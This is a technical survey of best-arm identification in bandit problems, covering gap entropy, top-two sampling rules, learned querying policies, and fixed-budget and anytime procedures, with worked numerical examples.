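*The Simulator* (Simchowitz, Jamieson and Recht, 2017) studies how many extra queries it takes to learn where to ask. Suppose there are n options whose mean values are non-negative and add up to 1, as shares of a vote would, and one of them has a value of 0.9. A learner who correctly guesses which option this is can confirm the guess by querying that option alone, because another option can be best only if this one's value is below 0.5. With normal noise of standard deviation 1, the formula for T* gives at most 33 queries at δ = 0.05, however many options there are. But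 a learner who starts without a guess has to find the option first. *The Simulator* proves that this takes on the order of the sum of 1/Δ² queries, which grows in proportion to n, even if the learner knows the full list of values but not which option has which.

The small-δ formula therefore gives the number of questions needed to *verify* the best option, and at moderate δ, *finding* it can take many more. When the gaps in the problem studied are all of similar size, the formula becomes accurate only once δ is exponentially small in the number of options. This seems an important warning for anyone who wants to use a person's known habits to save questions. Knowing those habits may make it possible to confirm a correct guess with very few questions, but do little to help find that guess.

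Without such constraints on the values, T* omits less, because it already includes queries about every option. It mainly omits the extra queries needed to discover the scale of the gaps, which are necessary even with two options. A learner that doesn't know the gap can test for a gap of 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, but each test is another opportunity for error. If it allows the k-th test an error probability proportional to δ/k², the total stays proportional to δ. The learner reaches a gap of Δ when k is about log₂(1/Δ), and the smaller error probability allowed at that point adds on the order of (1/Δ²) · ln ln(1/Δ) queries.

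R. H. Farrell proved in 1964 that no procedure can avoid this term for all small gaps. The term grows very slowly: ln ln(1/Δ) is 0.8 for a gap of 0.1 and 2.6 for a gap of one in a million. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity for Best Arm Identification* (Chen and Li, 2015) points out that a procedure can be tuned to avoid the term at infinitely many particular gaps. But it also proves, for the related task of deciding whether one option is above or below a known value, that every reliable procedure incurs the term somewhere in almost every interval of gaps between consecutive powers of e.

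### Gap entropy

With many options, the best procedures known before 2015 had bounds in which each option added its own ln ln(1/Δ) factor. Chen and Li found a procedure whose bound includes the full factor only for the closest rival. For the other options, the number of extra questions depends on how the required questions are spread over different scales. In *Open Problem*, Chen and Li (2016) proposed an exact measure of that spread.

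Sort the inferior options into groups by gap, with one group for gaps from 1/2 up to 1, one for gaps from 1/4 up to 1/2, and so on. Let H_k be the sum of 1/Δ² over group k, and p_k = H_k/H the group's share of the total. The *gap entropy* is

Ent = the sum of p_k · ln(1/p_k) over all groups that contain an option.

This is Shannon's entropy, the standard measure of how spread out a set of proportions is. Consider an instance with 21 inferior options:

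| Gap | Number of options | 1/Δ² for each | H_k | p_k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 16 | 4 | 64 | 1/3 |
| 1/4 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 1/3 |
| 1/8 | 1 | 64 | 64 | 1/3 |

Here H = 192 and Ent = ln 3, or about 1.10. Twelve inferior options, each with a gap of 1/4, also give H = 192, but they form a single group, so their entropy is zero.

The reason entropy comes in is that an elimination procedure has to divide its error allowance δ among the groups. If group k gets δ_k, eliminating it takes on the order of H_k · ln(1/δ_k) queries. The cheapest division gives each group an allowance in proportion to its share of H, so that δ_k = δ·p_k. In the example each group gets δ/3 and costs 64·ln(3/δ), and the total is 192·(ln(1/δ) + ln 3). For any instance, the same calculation gives

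H · (ln(1/δ) + Ent).

In the example, the entropy adds 37% to this expression at δ = 0.05 but only 8% at δ = 10⁻⁶, which is why it disappears from the small-δ theory. The entropy is also never large for lists of a realistic length. Each time the gap halves, a group needs only a quarter as many options for the same H_k, so ten groups with equal H_k would need about 350,000 options in total, and their entropy would be only ln 10, or about 2.3.

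Chen and Li conjectured that this expression gives the right order of magnitude for every instance. Their benchmark is the procedure that needs the fewest questions on the given instance, even if it was designed for that instance, as long as it is δ-correct on all others. They averaged the number of questions it asks over all the orders in which the options might be listed, since otherwise a procedure that starts by testing option 1 would have an unfair advantage whenever option 1 was best. They further conjectured that one procedure, with no advance knowledge of the gaps, could match this benchmark on every instance using an additional number of questions of order (1/Δmin²) · ln ln(1/Δmin), which is unavoidable when separating two options.

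Chen, Li and Qiao came close to answering this in *Towards Instance Optimal Bounds for Best Arm Identification* (2016). Their upper bound on the number of questions their procedure needs multiplies the two-option term by an extra factor that grows with the logarithms of K and 1/δ. Their lower bound covers only gaps that are powers of two and procedures that never become slower when someone removes an inferior option.

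### The proofs of 2026

Aronow, Kallus and Lopatto proved both conjectures in September 2026 in *A Positive Resolution of the Gap-Entropy Conjecture*. Yao and colleagues proved them concurrently and verified their main theorems in Lean, a proof assistant that checks every logical step by computer. Language models contributed to both papers. For Yao and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra did most of the derivations and the Lean work, and Claude Fable 5.1 then checked them.

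Dividing the error allowance explains why entropy adds to the number of questions one kind of procedure needs, but the lower bound must hold for every procedure. Both proofs therefore consider how often a procedure asks about an option. For a random option from group k, the typical number of questions is α_k · 4^k, where 4^k is about 1/Δ² in that group. The option's mean is then raised until it ties with the best. If α_k is small, the answers contain little evidence of the change, so the procedure still has a fair chance of asking about the option roughly 4^k times on the tied instance.

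So far, each group leads to a different tied instance, because a different inferior option has disappeared from the list. The proofs fix this with a second change, which gives an option from one fixed reference group the mean that the raised option used to have. Every group then leads to the same tied instance, and detecting both changes still takes little evidence.

On that single instance, the number of questions about the chosen option can't be near 4^k for two widely separated values of k. The probabilities of these outcomes therefore add up to at most 1, which means that only a few groups can have a small α_k. Aronow and colleagues derive the inequality

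sum over groups of exp(−8α_k) ≤ 1.

A similar inequality in information theory implies that a code can't have short words for every message, and that the average word length must be at least the entropy. Here the multiples α_k take the place of the word lengths, and the same reasoning shows that every δ-correct procedure makes at least H·Ent/32 queries on average over the orderings. The change-of-measure argument gives a second lower bound of 2H·kl(1−δ, δ), and together the two bounds have the conjectured form.

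The matching procedure has to divide its error allowance by shares of H without knowing H. Aronow and colleagues solve this by guessing H in stages, each with a budget one hundred times the last. Within a stage, the procedure looks for smaller and smaller gaps, and elimination step k gets an allowance proportional to the number of remaining options times 4^k, divided by the budget. If the budget runs out, the procedure discards everything and starts the next stage. Once the budget is large enough, a stage almost always succeeds, so the abandoned stages increase the expected total by only a constant factor.

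These theorems establish how the number of queries grows, but they are not useful for calculating it. Yao and colleagues' lower bound is H times the larger of 2kl(1−δ, δ) and Ent/4. In the example with 21 inferior options and δ = 0.05, the first number is 5.3 and the second is 0.27, so the bound is about 1,020 queries and the entropy does not affect it. The entropy would need to exceed 21 to matter here, which would require more than a billion groups. The characteristic time gives a tighter lower bound for the same instance, about 2,090 queries. For the upper bounds, the constants that Yao and colleagues verified for their procedures are above 10¹³, though they did not try to reduce them.

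The lower bound covers independent options with normal noise of known variance, mean values between 0 and 1 and a single best option. Aronow and colleagues' procedures also work for any noise with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, which includes scores on a bounded scale after suitable rescaling. Neither paper covers options with shared features, where an answer about one holiday also tells you about others. Yao and colleagues note that extending gap entropy to such problems would need further analysis.

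## How does top-two sampling pick the next question?

Track-and-Stop solves an optimization problem after every answer, treating the current averages as exact. *Top-two sampling* divides its questions among the options in almost the same way without computing a design. It picks the option that currently looks best and one rival that might still beat it, then asks about one of the two. Russo introduced the idea in 2016 to fix Thompson sampling, which asks too few questions about the rivals of the apparent best option.

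The main version, *top-two Thompson sampling*, starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution for the options' values before any questions. The answers turn the prior into a *posterior*, the updated distribution. With normal noise of standard deviation σ and a very vague prior, the posterior for an option with N answers is a normal distribution around its average, with standard deviation σ/√N. To pick a question, the learner does the following:

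1. Draw one possible value for every option from the posterior. The option with the highest drawn value is the *leader*.
2. With probability β, ask about the leader.
3. Otherwise, draw all the values again until a different option comes out highest. This option is the *challenger*, and the learner asks about it.

The only setting is β, usually set to 1/2. Suppose the posterior gives three options probabilities of 95%, 4% and 1% of being the best. If these probabilities stayed the same for the next hundred questions, Thompson sampling would ask about the options roughly 95, 4 and 1 times, while top-two Thompson sampling would ask about them roughly 50, 40 and 10 times. Redrawing excludes the leader but keeps the relative chances of the other two at four to one.

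Russo proposed two other rules. *Top-two probability sampling* takes the two options with the highest posterior probabilities of being best, without randomly drawing values. *Top-two value sampling* ranks options by how much each would beat the best of the others, averaged over the posterior and counted as zero wherever it doesn't beat them.

Russo tried all three with β = 1/2 on five options that get a "yes" 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the time. All three divided their questions in nearly the same way, with about half going to the best option and most of the rest to the runner-up. They needed fewer than half as many questions as equal sampling to reach the same posterior probability. Plain Thompson sampling needed over 60% more questions than its top-two version to reach a 95% posterior probability that one option was best, and over 250% more to reach 99%.

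### How the effort balances itself

A learner has to decide what share of its questions to spend on the apparent best option and how to split the rest among the rivals. The parameter β sets that share. Russo's main insight was that, once β is chosen, the rule splits the remaining questions well without further tuning.

The posterior probability that a rival is the best falls roughly like exp(−Z), where Z is the evidence against it in the stopping test. If Z is 5 for one rival and 8 for another, the first is about e³, or 20, times as likely to be chosen as the challenger. It therefore gets nearly all the challenger's questions until the evidence against it has caught up. In the long run, the evidence against every rival grows at the same rate, as it does under the best design. Equal sampling doesn't correct such imbalances, and in the five-option experiment it collected about ten times as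 much evidence against the worst option as against the runner-up.

T_β is the characteristic time when the best option must receive a share β of the questions. Russo proved that, under any of the three rules, the posterior probability that some other option is best shrinks like exp(−n/T_β) after n questions, the fastest rate possible for any rule that gives the best option the same share. With the ideal β, T_β equals T*, and this rate is the fastest possible for any rule.

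The learner doesn't know the ideal β, but with β = 1/2 it needs at most twice as many questions in the limit as it would with the ideal β. Suppose the best design uses n questions. With 2n questions and β = 1/2, the learner asks n about the best option and n about its rivals. The best design allocates at most n to either, so the learner can ask about every option at least as often as under that design. Extra answers never lower the expected evidence, so 2n questions are enough.

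Using β = 1/2 usually adds far fewer questions than that. With normal noise, the ideal β, the best option's share of the questions, is never above 1/2, and it is lowest when all the rivals are equally good. With nine equal rivals, the ideal β is 1/4, and using 1/2 takes 25% more questions. With a hundred equal rivals, it takes 67% more. For the ten holiday plans, the ideal β is 44.6%, and using 1/2 raises the minimum at δ = 0.05 from 96 questions to 97.

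Russo's theorem describes how fast the posterior becomes certain, so it doesn't give the number of questions a δ-correct procedure asks before it stops. The proof also assumes the possible values lie in a bounded range. This excludes normal priors, which are common in practice and appear in several of Russo's experiments.

Those experiments covered fourteen instances with five to fifteen options and measured the number of questions needed to reach a posterior probability of 99%. Tuning β to the instance reduced that number by up to 15% when all the rivals were equally good, but didn't reduce it on most of the other instances. Russo also tested a rule that was given the true values and followed the best design for them exactly. It needed at least 19% more questions than top-two sampling with β = 1/2 on every instance, and more than twice as many on the worst one. Russo didn't establish why,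 but suggested that a fixed design can't react to unusual answers. When the first few answers about an option are very bad, top-two sampling soon stops asking about it, while the fixed design keeps asking at the planned rate.

### Picking the challenger by its evidence score

Redrawing takes longer as the learner becomes more certain. When the posterior probability that the leader isn't the best is one in a million, finding a challenger takes about a million draws. *An ε-Best-Arm Identification Algorithm for Fixed-Confidence and Beyond* (2023) cites experiments in which finding a single challenger took millions of draws.

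In 2020 Xuedong Shang and colleagues replaced the redrawing with a calculation. Let m₁ be the leader's average after N₁ answers, and m₂ a rival's average after N₂ answers. For normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, the rival's *evidence score* is

(m₁ − m₂)² / (2(1/N₁ + 1/N₂)).

The challenger is the rival with the lowest score. This score is another form of the quantity Z from Track-and-Stop's stopping test, so the learner has to compute it anyway. In the fully deterministic form, the leader is the option with the highest average.

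| Rival | Average | Answers | Evidence score | Posterior probability of beating the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.8 | 20 | 0.27 | 23% |
| C | 0.6 | 5 | 0.36 | 20% |
| C, with fewer answers | 0.6 | 3 | 0.22 | 25% |

The probabilities assume a very vague prior. B has a lower score than C, so B is the challenger. If C had only three answers, its score would drop to 0.22 and C would be the challenger, even though its average is further from the leader's. An average of three answers can easily be much too low. The random version would choose B and C almost equally often in this situation, but the deterministic version always chooses the one with the lowest score.

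Suppose the averages in the example stay the same and the learner alternates between leader and challenger. After nine more questions each about the leader and B, B's score overtakes C's, and C becomes the challenger. One answer about C raises its score from 0.36 to 0.43, and B is the challenger again for roughly the next seven turns. In the long run, the learner asks between six and seven questions about B for every question about C. The procedure stops when the lowest score passes a threshold, so the challenger's questions always go to the comparison that is delaying the stop.

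Without random draws, the rule can get stuck on two inferior options that have exactly the same value, as Bandyopadhyay, Juneja and Agrawal (2024) describe in *Optimal Top-Two Method for Best Arm Identification and Fluid Analysis*. If the first few answers about the best option are unusually low, the two inferior options can become leader and challenger. Because their values are equal, the score between them stays low however often the learner asks about them. The best option's score is higher, so the learner may never return to it.

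Jourdan, Degenne and colleagues (2022), in *Top Two Algorithms Revisited*, proposed adding ln N₂ to each rival's score, which makes an option that has already had many questions less likely to be the challenger. This can change the choice considerably when there is little evidence. In the example, the adjusted scores are 3.26 for B and 1.97 for C, so the learner asks about C. The logarithm matters less as the evidence grows.

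*Sharp Non-Asymptotic Analysis of the Penalized Challenger in β-EB-TCI for Bernoulli Bandits* (Nguyen and Dam, 2026) measured how much this adjustment helps. The test used one option with a "yes" rate of 60% and three at 56%, with an error probability of one in 100 million. With the adjustment, the procedure needed about 105,600 questions on average. Without it, 12.8% of runs reached the 700,000-question limit before finishing, and the average rose to at least 188,000.

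### Setting β automatically

Wei You and colleagues proposed a way to adjust β during the questioning in 2023. For normal noise, as Jourdan and Degenne (2022), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of a UCB-based Top Two Algorithm*, explain, the formula is

β = N₂ / (N₁ + N₂),

where N₂ is now the challenger's number of answers. In the example, with 40 answers about the leader and 20 about B, the learner asks about the leader with probability 1/3. The option with fewer answers is more likely to get the next question.

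A short calculation shows why this leads to the best design. Let p_a be the proportion of rounds in which option a is the challenger, and suppose the shares λ have settled. Option a gets a question in a proportion λ_1/(λ_1 + λ_a) of those rounds, so λ_a = p_a · λ_1/(λ_1 + λ_a). The leader gets the rest, so λ_1 is the sum of p_a · λ_a/(λ_1 + λ_a) over the rivals. Substituting the first equation into the second gives λ_1 = Σ λ_a²/λ_1, or λ_1² = Σ λ_a². The best design satisfies this condition when the noise is normal. It must also have equal evidence against every rival, which the choice of challenger already ensures.

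Bandyopadhyay and colleagues enforce the same condition without using probabilities. For normal noise, their rule asks about the leader if the square of its answer count is less than the sum of the squares of its rivals' counts, and about the challenger otherwise. In the example, the leader's square is 40² = 1,600 and the rivals' sum is 20² + 5² = 425, so the next question is about B. A more general formula covers yes/no answers and other common noise types. They proved that if the rule also forces occasional questions about neglected options, the expected number of questions divided by ln(1/δ) approaches T*, as it does for Track-and-Stop. Their rule doesn't require solving for the best design at each step.

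Their proof starts with an idealized version of the rule, in which questioning is continuous and the averages are exact. In this version, the lowest evidence score rises until it meets the next lowest, then the two rise together until they meet a third, and so on. Once all the scores are rising together, the shares match the best design's and stay there. The proof then shows that the real rule, with its separate questions and noisy averages, stays close to this path. Reaching the best design's shares can take a while. For the ten holiday plans, the ideal share of the plan worth 2 is about 0.2%, so even one question about it exceeds that share until the assistant has asked about 450 questions in total. It may well have stopped by then, although one extra question does little harm.

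Simulations by Jourdan and Degenne suggest that adjusting β helps most on hard instances, where the formula of You et al. gave a large speed-up over β = 1/2. The speed-up on randomly drawn instances was moderate.

### Guarantees for a finite number of questions

Russo's theorem does not cover the number of questions before stopping. Shang and colleagues proved that, for normal noise, top-two Thompson sampling with a likelihood-ratio stopping test needs about T_β · ln(1/δ) questions as δ goes to zero. They proved the same result for when the learner calculates the challenger.

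Jourdan and colleagues extended this to answers on any bounded scale, such as scores from 0 to 10, without assuming anything about the shape of the noise. To draw possible values for an option without a model of the answers, their random version takes a randomly weighted average of the option's past answers and the lowest and highest scores on the scale. They tested the rules on choosing a planting date for a rain-fed crop, whose yields can cluster around several levels. Most of the top-two rules did much better than the standard methods in the comparison.

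A rule with a guarantee for vanishing δ can still perform badly at larger δ. Jourdan and Degenne point out that the plain deterministic rule has such a guarantee, yet at δ = 0.01 it took about ten or more times as many questions as its competitors. They proved the first bound for a top-two rule that holds at every δ. It also allows rivals to have equal values, which earlier proofs excluded. The bound is loose, with a main term twice as large as the limit theory requires.

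Jourdan and Degenne's rule takes as its leader the option with the highest average plus a bonus that shrinks as the option gets more answers. This is a standard method for keeping cumulative regret low. Used alone, it would collect too few answers about the rivals, but in a top-two rule the challenger makes up for that. Their argument works for any method that picks the best option as leader in all but a vanishing share of rounds. In simulations with 5,000 random instances of ten options and δ = 0.1, their rule performed about as well as the other top-two rules and slightly better than Track-and-Stop.

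Nguyen and Dam removed the extra factor of two, both for yes/no answers and for the version with the ln N₂ adjustment. Their bound on the expected number of questions is T_β · ln(1/δ) plus a term that grows only slightly faster than the square root of ln(1/δ). To cover every instance with a single best option, they force a question about the least-queried option whenever it has fewer than √(t/K) answers after t questions. In their tests with tied rivals, forced questions made up less than 0.01% of the total. It is still unknown whether the bound holds for all instances with ties when no questions are forced.

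They also tested the simple prediction that the procedure stops when t/T_β exceeds the stopping threshold. In all 90 combinations of instance, β, δ and version, the average number of questions was within 4.2% of the prediction. However, the threshold includes large terms besides ln(1/δ). On the instance with three rivals at 56%, T_β · ln(1/δ) is about 45,000 even at an error probability of one in 100 million, less than half of the 105,600 questions the procedure took.

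### When the leader is the wrong thing to ask about

All these results assume that an answer about one option gives no information about the others. *Pure Exploration via Frank-Wolfe Self-Play* (Liu, Qin and You, 2025) gives an example in which dropping this assumption makes top-two sampling wasteful. Each option's value is a weighted sum of two features, and the true weights are 1 and 0. Option 1 has features (1, 0), option 2 has (0, 1) and option 3 has (−2, 0), so their values are 1, 0 and −2.

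Option 1 is the best, but the best design never asks about it. Options 1 and 3 both depend only on the first weight, and option 3 magnifies it by two. With the same noise, an answer about option 3 therefore carries four times as much information about that weight. The best design puts two thirds of the questions on option 2 and one third on option 3. Top-two sampling with β = 1/2 and the lowest-score challenger divides its questions between options 1 and 2, and needs about 1.8 times as many. As Liu and colleagues explain, it looks for options that could be best, and these need not be the most informative ones to ask about. (The rule also has weaker guarantees when the number of questions is fixed in advance.)

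### Querying rules learned by a neural network

Researchers can train a neural network to choose the questions instead of deriving a rule from theory. *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025) uses a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to pick the queries and a second network to infer the answer from the results. Both networks train on many problems of the same kind. On a new problem, their weights stay fixed, and they adapt only through the record of queries and answers so far.

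*In-Context Pure Exploration in Continuous Decision Spaces* (Russo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to problems where the possible recommendations form a continuum, such as all the points on a map. Its first author is Alessio Russo, not the Daniel Russo who proposed top-two sampling. One of the paper's querying rules adapts top-two sampling by redrawing, half the time, until it gets a point further from the current recommendation than the first draw was.

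They measured accuracy and the number of queries on four artificial tasks and on a search for the highest copper concentration in regions absent from the training data. The learned rules reached the target accuracy on all five tasks, including the 90% target in the copper search. Standard optimization methods missed the target on every task where they applied, even with more queries than the learned rules typically used, but those methods aren't designed to guarantee a given accuracy. On a task where a linear formula gave the options' values, a version of Track-and-Stop that used the formula needed fewer queries than the learned rules.

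The learned rules also aim for a weaker guarantee than δ-correctness, which requires a procedure to be right with probability 1−δ on every problem. They only have to reach that probability on average over the problems they might face. A holiday assistant trained on simulated travelers could meet a 95% target overall and still often book the wrong plan for people with unusual tastes.

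## What if the number of questions is fixed in advance?

Anyone studying what people prefer usually gets a fixed amount of their time. A survey company sells a panel of 500 answers, or a participant agrees to a half-hour session, and the questions stop when that runs out, even if the leading options are still close. Audibert, Bubeck and Munos give the example of a mobile phone that has a very short time before a call to test noisy radio channels and pick the best (*Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits*).

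In this fixed-budget setting, the learner only has to decide how to divide T queries among K options. It needs no stopping rule, but it can't be δ-correct, because no procedure can guarantee 95% reliability from 240 queries if the gaps might be tiny. Researchers instead study how fast the error probability falls as T grows. For sensible procedures it falls roughly like exp(−T/h), where h depends on the instance and the procedure, so making an error ten times less likely takes about 2.3h additional queries.

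### Dropping options on a schedule

*Successive Rejects*, which Audibert and colleagues proposed, drops one option at a time:

1. Divide the budget into K−1 phases.
2. In each phase, ask about all the remaining options equally often.
3. At the end of the phase, drop the option with the lowest average.
4. Recommend the option that is left after the last phase.

The phase lengths are set so that, by the end of a phase that starts with i options, each of those options has had about T/(c·i) answers in total. The constant c = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K, which is slightly more than ln K, is chosen so that the answers across all options add up to T.

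*Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Karnin, Koren and Somekh, 2013) presents Sequential Halving, which starts with K options and drops half of those remaining after each round. It divides the query budget equally among log₂ K rounds. With eight options and 240 queries, each of the three rounds gets 80 queries. That allows 10 queries about each option in the first round, 20 about each of the remaining four in the second, and 40 about each of the last two in the third.

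| Procedure | Total answers per option, from the first dropped to the last two |
|---|---|
| Equal questioning | 30 about each |
| Successive Rejects | 14, 15, 18, 21, 27, 35, 53, 53 |
| Sequential Halving | 10, 10, 10, 10, 30, 30, 70, 70 |

(Rounding leaves Successive Rejects with four unused queries.) If the two best options are 0.3 points apart and the noise has a standard deviation of one point, their averages are in the wrong order 12% of the time after 30 answers each, 6% after 53 and 4% after 70. Sequential Halving gets the most answers about the finalists, but it drops half the options after only ten answers about each.

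The standard analysis of Sequential Halving uses only the answers from the current round. In the example, the final decision would then use 40 answers per option and have a 9% error rate, so discarding earlier answers is a bad idea in practice. *SHPRR* (Nouli, Sentenac and Schiffer, 2026) uses this version for its proofs because it permits sharper guarantees, but keeps all the answers in its experiments.

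### How fast the error probability falls

Sort the options from best to worst, and let Δ_i be the gap of the i-th best. Then

H2 = the largest value of i/Δ_i², for i from 2 to K.

Audibert and colleagues proved that, for answers between 0 and 1, Successive Rejects names the wrong option with probability at most

(K(K−1)/2) · exp(−(T−K)/(c·H2)).

Since c is close to ln K, the error probability falls at least as fast as exp(−T/(H2·log K)), apart from the factor in front.

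H2 comes from bounding the probability that the procedure drops the best option in each phase. When i options remain, only K−i have been dropped, so at least one remaining option has a gap of Δ_i or more. The best option can be dropped only if its average is below that option's. By Hoeffding's inequality, this has probability at most exp(−nΔ_i²) after n answers about each. Substituting n = T/(c·i) gives a bound of exp(−TΔ_i²/(c·i)), which is highest in the phase where i/Δ_i² is largest, and H2 is that largest value.

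H2 is at most H + 1/Δmin², the sum that includes queries about the best option, and at least that sum divided by ln(2K). For the travel company with ten plans, H2 is 200 if there is one close rival and 1,000 if there are nine. With one close rival, the bound puts the error probability below 5% for a budget of about 3,300 customers. Successive elimination needed around 10,500 because it also had to determine when it could safely stop. With nine close rivals, the bound for 3,300 customers is above 1 and gives no guarantee. The company doesn't know beforehand how many close rivals there are.

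In the fixed-confidence setting, the number of queries needed for very small δ is of order H·log(1/δ), with no log K. Researchers therefore often assumed that some fixed-budget procedure would have an error probability of order exp(−T/H) on every instance. Carpentier and Locatelli (2016), in *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem*, proved that none does. For every procedure and a large enough budget, there is an instance on which the error probability is at least

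(1/6) · exp(−400T/(H·ln K)).

A simplified version of the problem shows where the logarithm comes from. Suppose the answers so far suggest that option 1 is best and the others are equally spaced below it. Any other option might still be the best if its answers were unlucky. Let instance i be the one where option i is as far above option 1 as it now appears to be below it, and let H_i be the value of H there. To keep the error probability near exp(−T/H_i) on that instance, the learner needs about T/(Δ_i²·H_i) queries about option i, ignoring constants. With equal spacing, this is roughly T divided by the option's rank. The learner has to guard against all these instances at once, so it needs about T·(1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K) queries. This exceeds the budget by a factor that grows like ln K, whereas a learner in the fixed-confidence setting could keep asking.

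Carpentier and Locatelli attribute the logarithm to not knowing H. Audibert and colleagues give another procedure that takes H as an input and has a bound of order exp(−T/(18H)), without the logarithm. They did not find a way to estimate H during questioning that provably preserves this bound. The hardest instances have many options close to the best, so H2 is about as large as H.

The theorem is of little use for short lists, though, because the constant 400 means its bound is above exp(−T/H) only if ln K is more than about 400. It shows how the difficulty grows with the number of options, but it doesn't settle whether a fixed budget makes choosing among ten options any harder.

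### Can one procedure be the best everywhere?

A sharper comparison uses the *static oracle*, an imaginary learner that knows all the true values, chooses the best proportions for its queries beforehand and never changes them. At the end it recommends the option with the highest observed average, ignoring what it knows. For normal noise, its error probability after T questions falls like exp(−T/T*), where T* is the characteristic time from the fixed-confidence theory. For the ten holiday plans, T* is about 36, so 83 more questions make an error ten times less likely.

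Track-and-Stop matches such an oracle on every instance as δ approaches zero, without knowing the values. Qin asked in 2022 whether anything similar is possible with a fixed budget. This would require a benchmark for each instance, called a *complexity*, that no procedure can beat, and a single procedure that reaches it on every instance. Both exist for two options with normal noise of known variance.

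*Minimax Optimal Algorithms for Fixed-Budget Best Arm Identification* (Komiyama, Tsuchiya and Honda, 2022) explains why adapting to the instance is harder with a fixed budget. A learner could use its first √T queries to estimate the values and then follow the best design for those estimates. The estimates are badly wrong with a probability of about exp(−a√T) for some constant a. This probability goes to zero as T grows, so it hardly affects the average number of queries in the fixed-confidence setting. But it is much larger than exp(−T/h) when T is large, so with a fixed budget it would dominate the error probability. To make the estimates reliable enough, the learner would have to use a fixed fraction of its budget on them.

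Their example has three options with "yes" rates of 60%, 50% and slightly under 50%, say 49%. If the first option gets unlucky answers, it can look like a 40% option. The other two would then seem to be competing for best, and the best fixed-confidence design for those apparent rates would spend only about one query in 400 on the first option, or 25 out of a budget of 10,000. An option with a 60% rate gets ten or fewer "yes" answers out of 25 about 3% of the time, and a learner following the design would then have little reason to ask about it again. Dividing the queries equally among the options would give an error probability below one in 10¹⁴. Moving the second and third rates closer together makes the design perform arbitrarily badly, even though the best option stays easy to find.

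In *On the Existence of a Complexity in Fixed Budget Bandit Identification*, Degenne (2023) made Qin's question precise and proved that if a complexity exists, it must be the static oracle's rate. Degenne then showed that no complexity exists for two options with yes/no answers, or for normal noise with at least e^(80/3) options. That is about 380 billion options, so the cases of practical interest remained open.

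*Fundamental Limitations of Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification* (Goldberger, 2026) closed the gap. It shows that with K options, where K is at least three, every procedure has some instance on which it needs at least 1 + ln(K)/8 times as many queries as the static oracle to reach the same very small error probability. The result covers normal noise, yes/no answers and other common noise types. The exact sum behind the formula gives a factor of about 1.17 for three options and 1.80 for ten.

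The proof uses instances that require incompatible designs. For three options, they look like this:

| Instance | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Share of queries needed to match the static oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the answers suggest | 0 | −1 | −1,000,000 | – |
| Option 2 is really best | −10 | 9 | −1,000,000 | 100% on options 1 and 2 |
| Option 3 is really best | 0 | −1 | 10,000,000 | 17% on option 3 |

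Suppose the observed averages match the first row, so the learner recommends option 1. If the true values are those in the second row, the answers for both options 1 and 2 must have been misleading, which is less likely the more often the learner queried them. The static oracle for the second row uses nearly all its queries on these two options, so the learner must do the same to perform as well.

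If the third row is true, the learner's results are misleading only for option 3. The static oracle spends 41% of its queries on option 3 and 29% on each of the others. It is most likely to err when its estimates of option 3 and one rival are both moderately off, which is more likely than the estimate of option 3 alone being off by the whole distance. The learner can therefore match the oracle's error probability with only 17% of its queries on option 3.

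Together these shares make 117%, and the learner can't tell from the answers which instance it should guard against. It must fall short on at least one of them by a factor of 1.17. Each further option adds another requirement, for example 13% for the fourth. (The percentages are exact in the limit where the values are even more spread out. For noise that isn't normal, Goldberger shrinks all the distances by the same factor, since nearby values behave almost as they do with normal noise.)

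These are strange instances, with one gap about a million times as large as another. The theorem only rules out a guarantee for all instances, so some procedure might still do as well as the static oracle on every list a person is likely to choose from.

Qin also asked whether any procedure is at least as good as equal questioning on every instance and better on some. Wang and colleagues showed in 2024 that none exists for two options with yes/no answers. Goldberger reports that Imbens and colleagues built one in 2025 for three or more options whose answers are normally distributed and equally noisy.

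### When the questioning may end at any moment

Successive Rejects and Sequential Halving require a budget fixed in advance, but a person may get bored and leave. An *anytime* procedure can give a sensible recommendation whenever the questioning ends. Sequential Halving can be made anytime by running it with a small budget, then restarting it with double the budget each time, but this wastes the answers from earlier runs.

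Top-two sampling, which alternates between the apparent best option and its strongest rival, can also run without a budget set in advance. But Komiyama, Jang and Honda (2026), in *Rate-optimal Design for Anytime Best Arm Identification*, point out that the error probability of the two top-two rules they tested does not fall exponentially with the budget in this setting. Their test instance had one best option, two equal runners-up and 37 much worse options. With exponential decay, raising the budget from 2,000 to 20,000 queries would multiply the logarithm of the error probability by ten. The logarithm grew only 1.9-fold for a rule that draws its leader at random and 1.2-fold for the deterministic rule. Successive Rejects made no mistakes in 10,000 runs with 10,000 queries. The top-two rules probably get stuck on the equal runners-up after a few unlucky answers about the best option, as can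 also happen in the fixed-confidence setting. The chance of this depends on the first few answers, so a larger budget does little to reduce it.

Komiyama, Jang and Honda propose a rule called *Simple Tracking*. After each answer, it computes a target share for every option and asks about the option furthest below its target. An inferior-looking option's target is proportional to

1/(Δ_i² · H_i),

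where Δ_i is its apparent gap and H_i is again the value of H if the option were as far above the leader as it now seems to be below. This is the same quantity as in the argument for the logarithm, so the rule shares out the budget according to how many queries each possible mistake requires. The leader gets the same target as the rival with the largest one.

In the three-option example with apparent rates of 40%, 50% and 49%, the target shares of queries are 22%, 39% and 39%. The best option, which looks worst through bad luck, now gets more than one query in five, compared with one in 400 under the fixed-confidence design.

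A variant called *Almost Tracking* groups its questions into batches and divides each batch among all the options that are below target, so a sudden change in one average can't draw all the questions to a single option. Komiyama, Jang and Honda proved that Almost Tracking's error probability falls at least as fast as exp(−CT/(H·log K)) for some constant C, which is the best possible guarantee in terms of H, up to the constant. They have no such proof for Simple Tracking.

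They compared the procedures on ten instances with 40 options, using budgets at which the best procedure was wrong 1% to 10% of the time. The score below is R, where exp(−RT/H) is the error probability on each procedure's worst instance. Doubling the score halves the number of queries needed.

| Procedure | Needs the budget in advance? | Worst score |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Tracking | No | 0.54 |
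| Almost Tracking | No | 0.51 |
| Successive Rejects | Yes | 0.46 |
| Top-two, random leader | No | 0.40 |
| Sequential Halving, discarding earlier answers | Yes | 0.22 |
| Top-two, deterministic | No | 0.18 |
| Equal questioning | No | 0.16 |
| Sequential Halving, restarted with doubled budgets | No | 0.11 |

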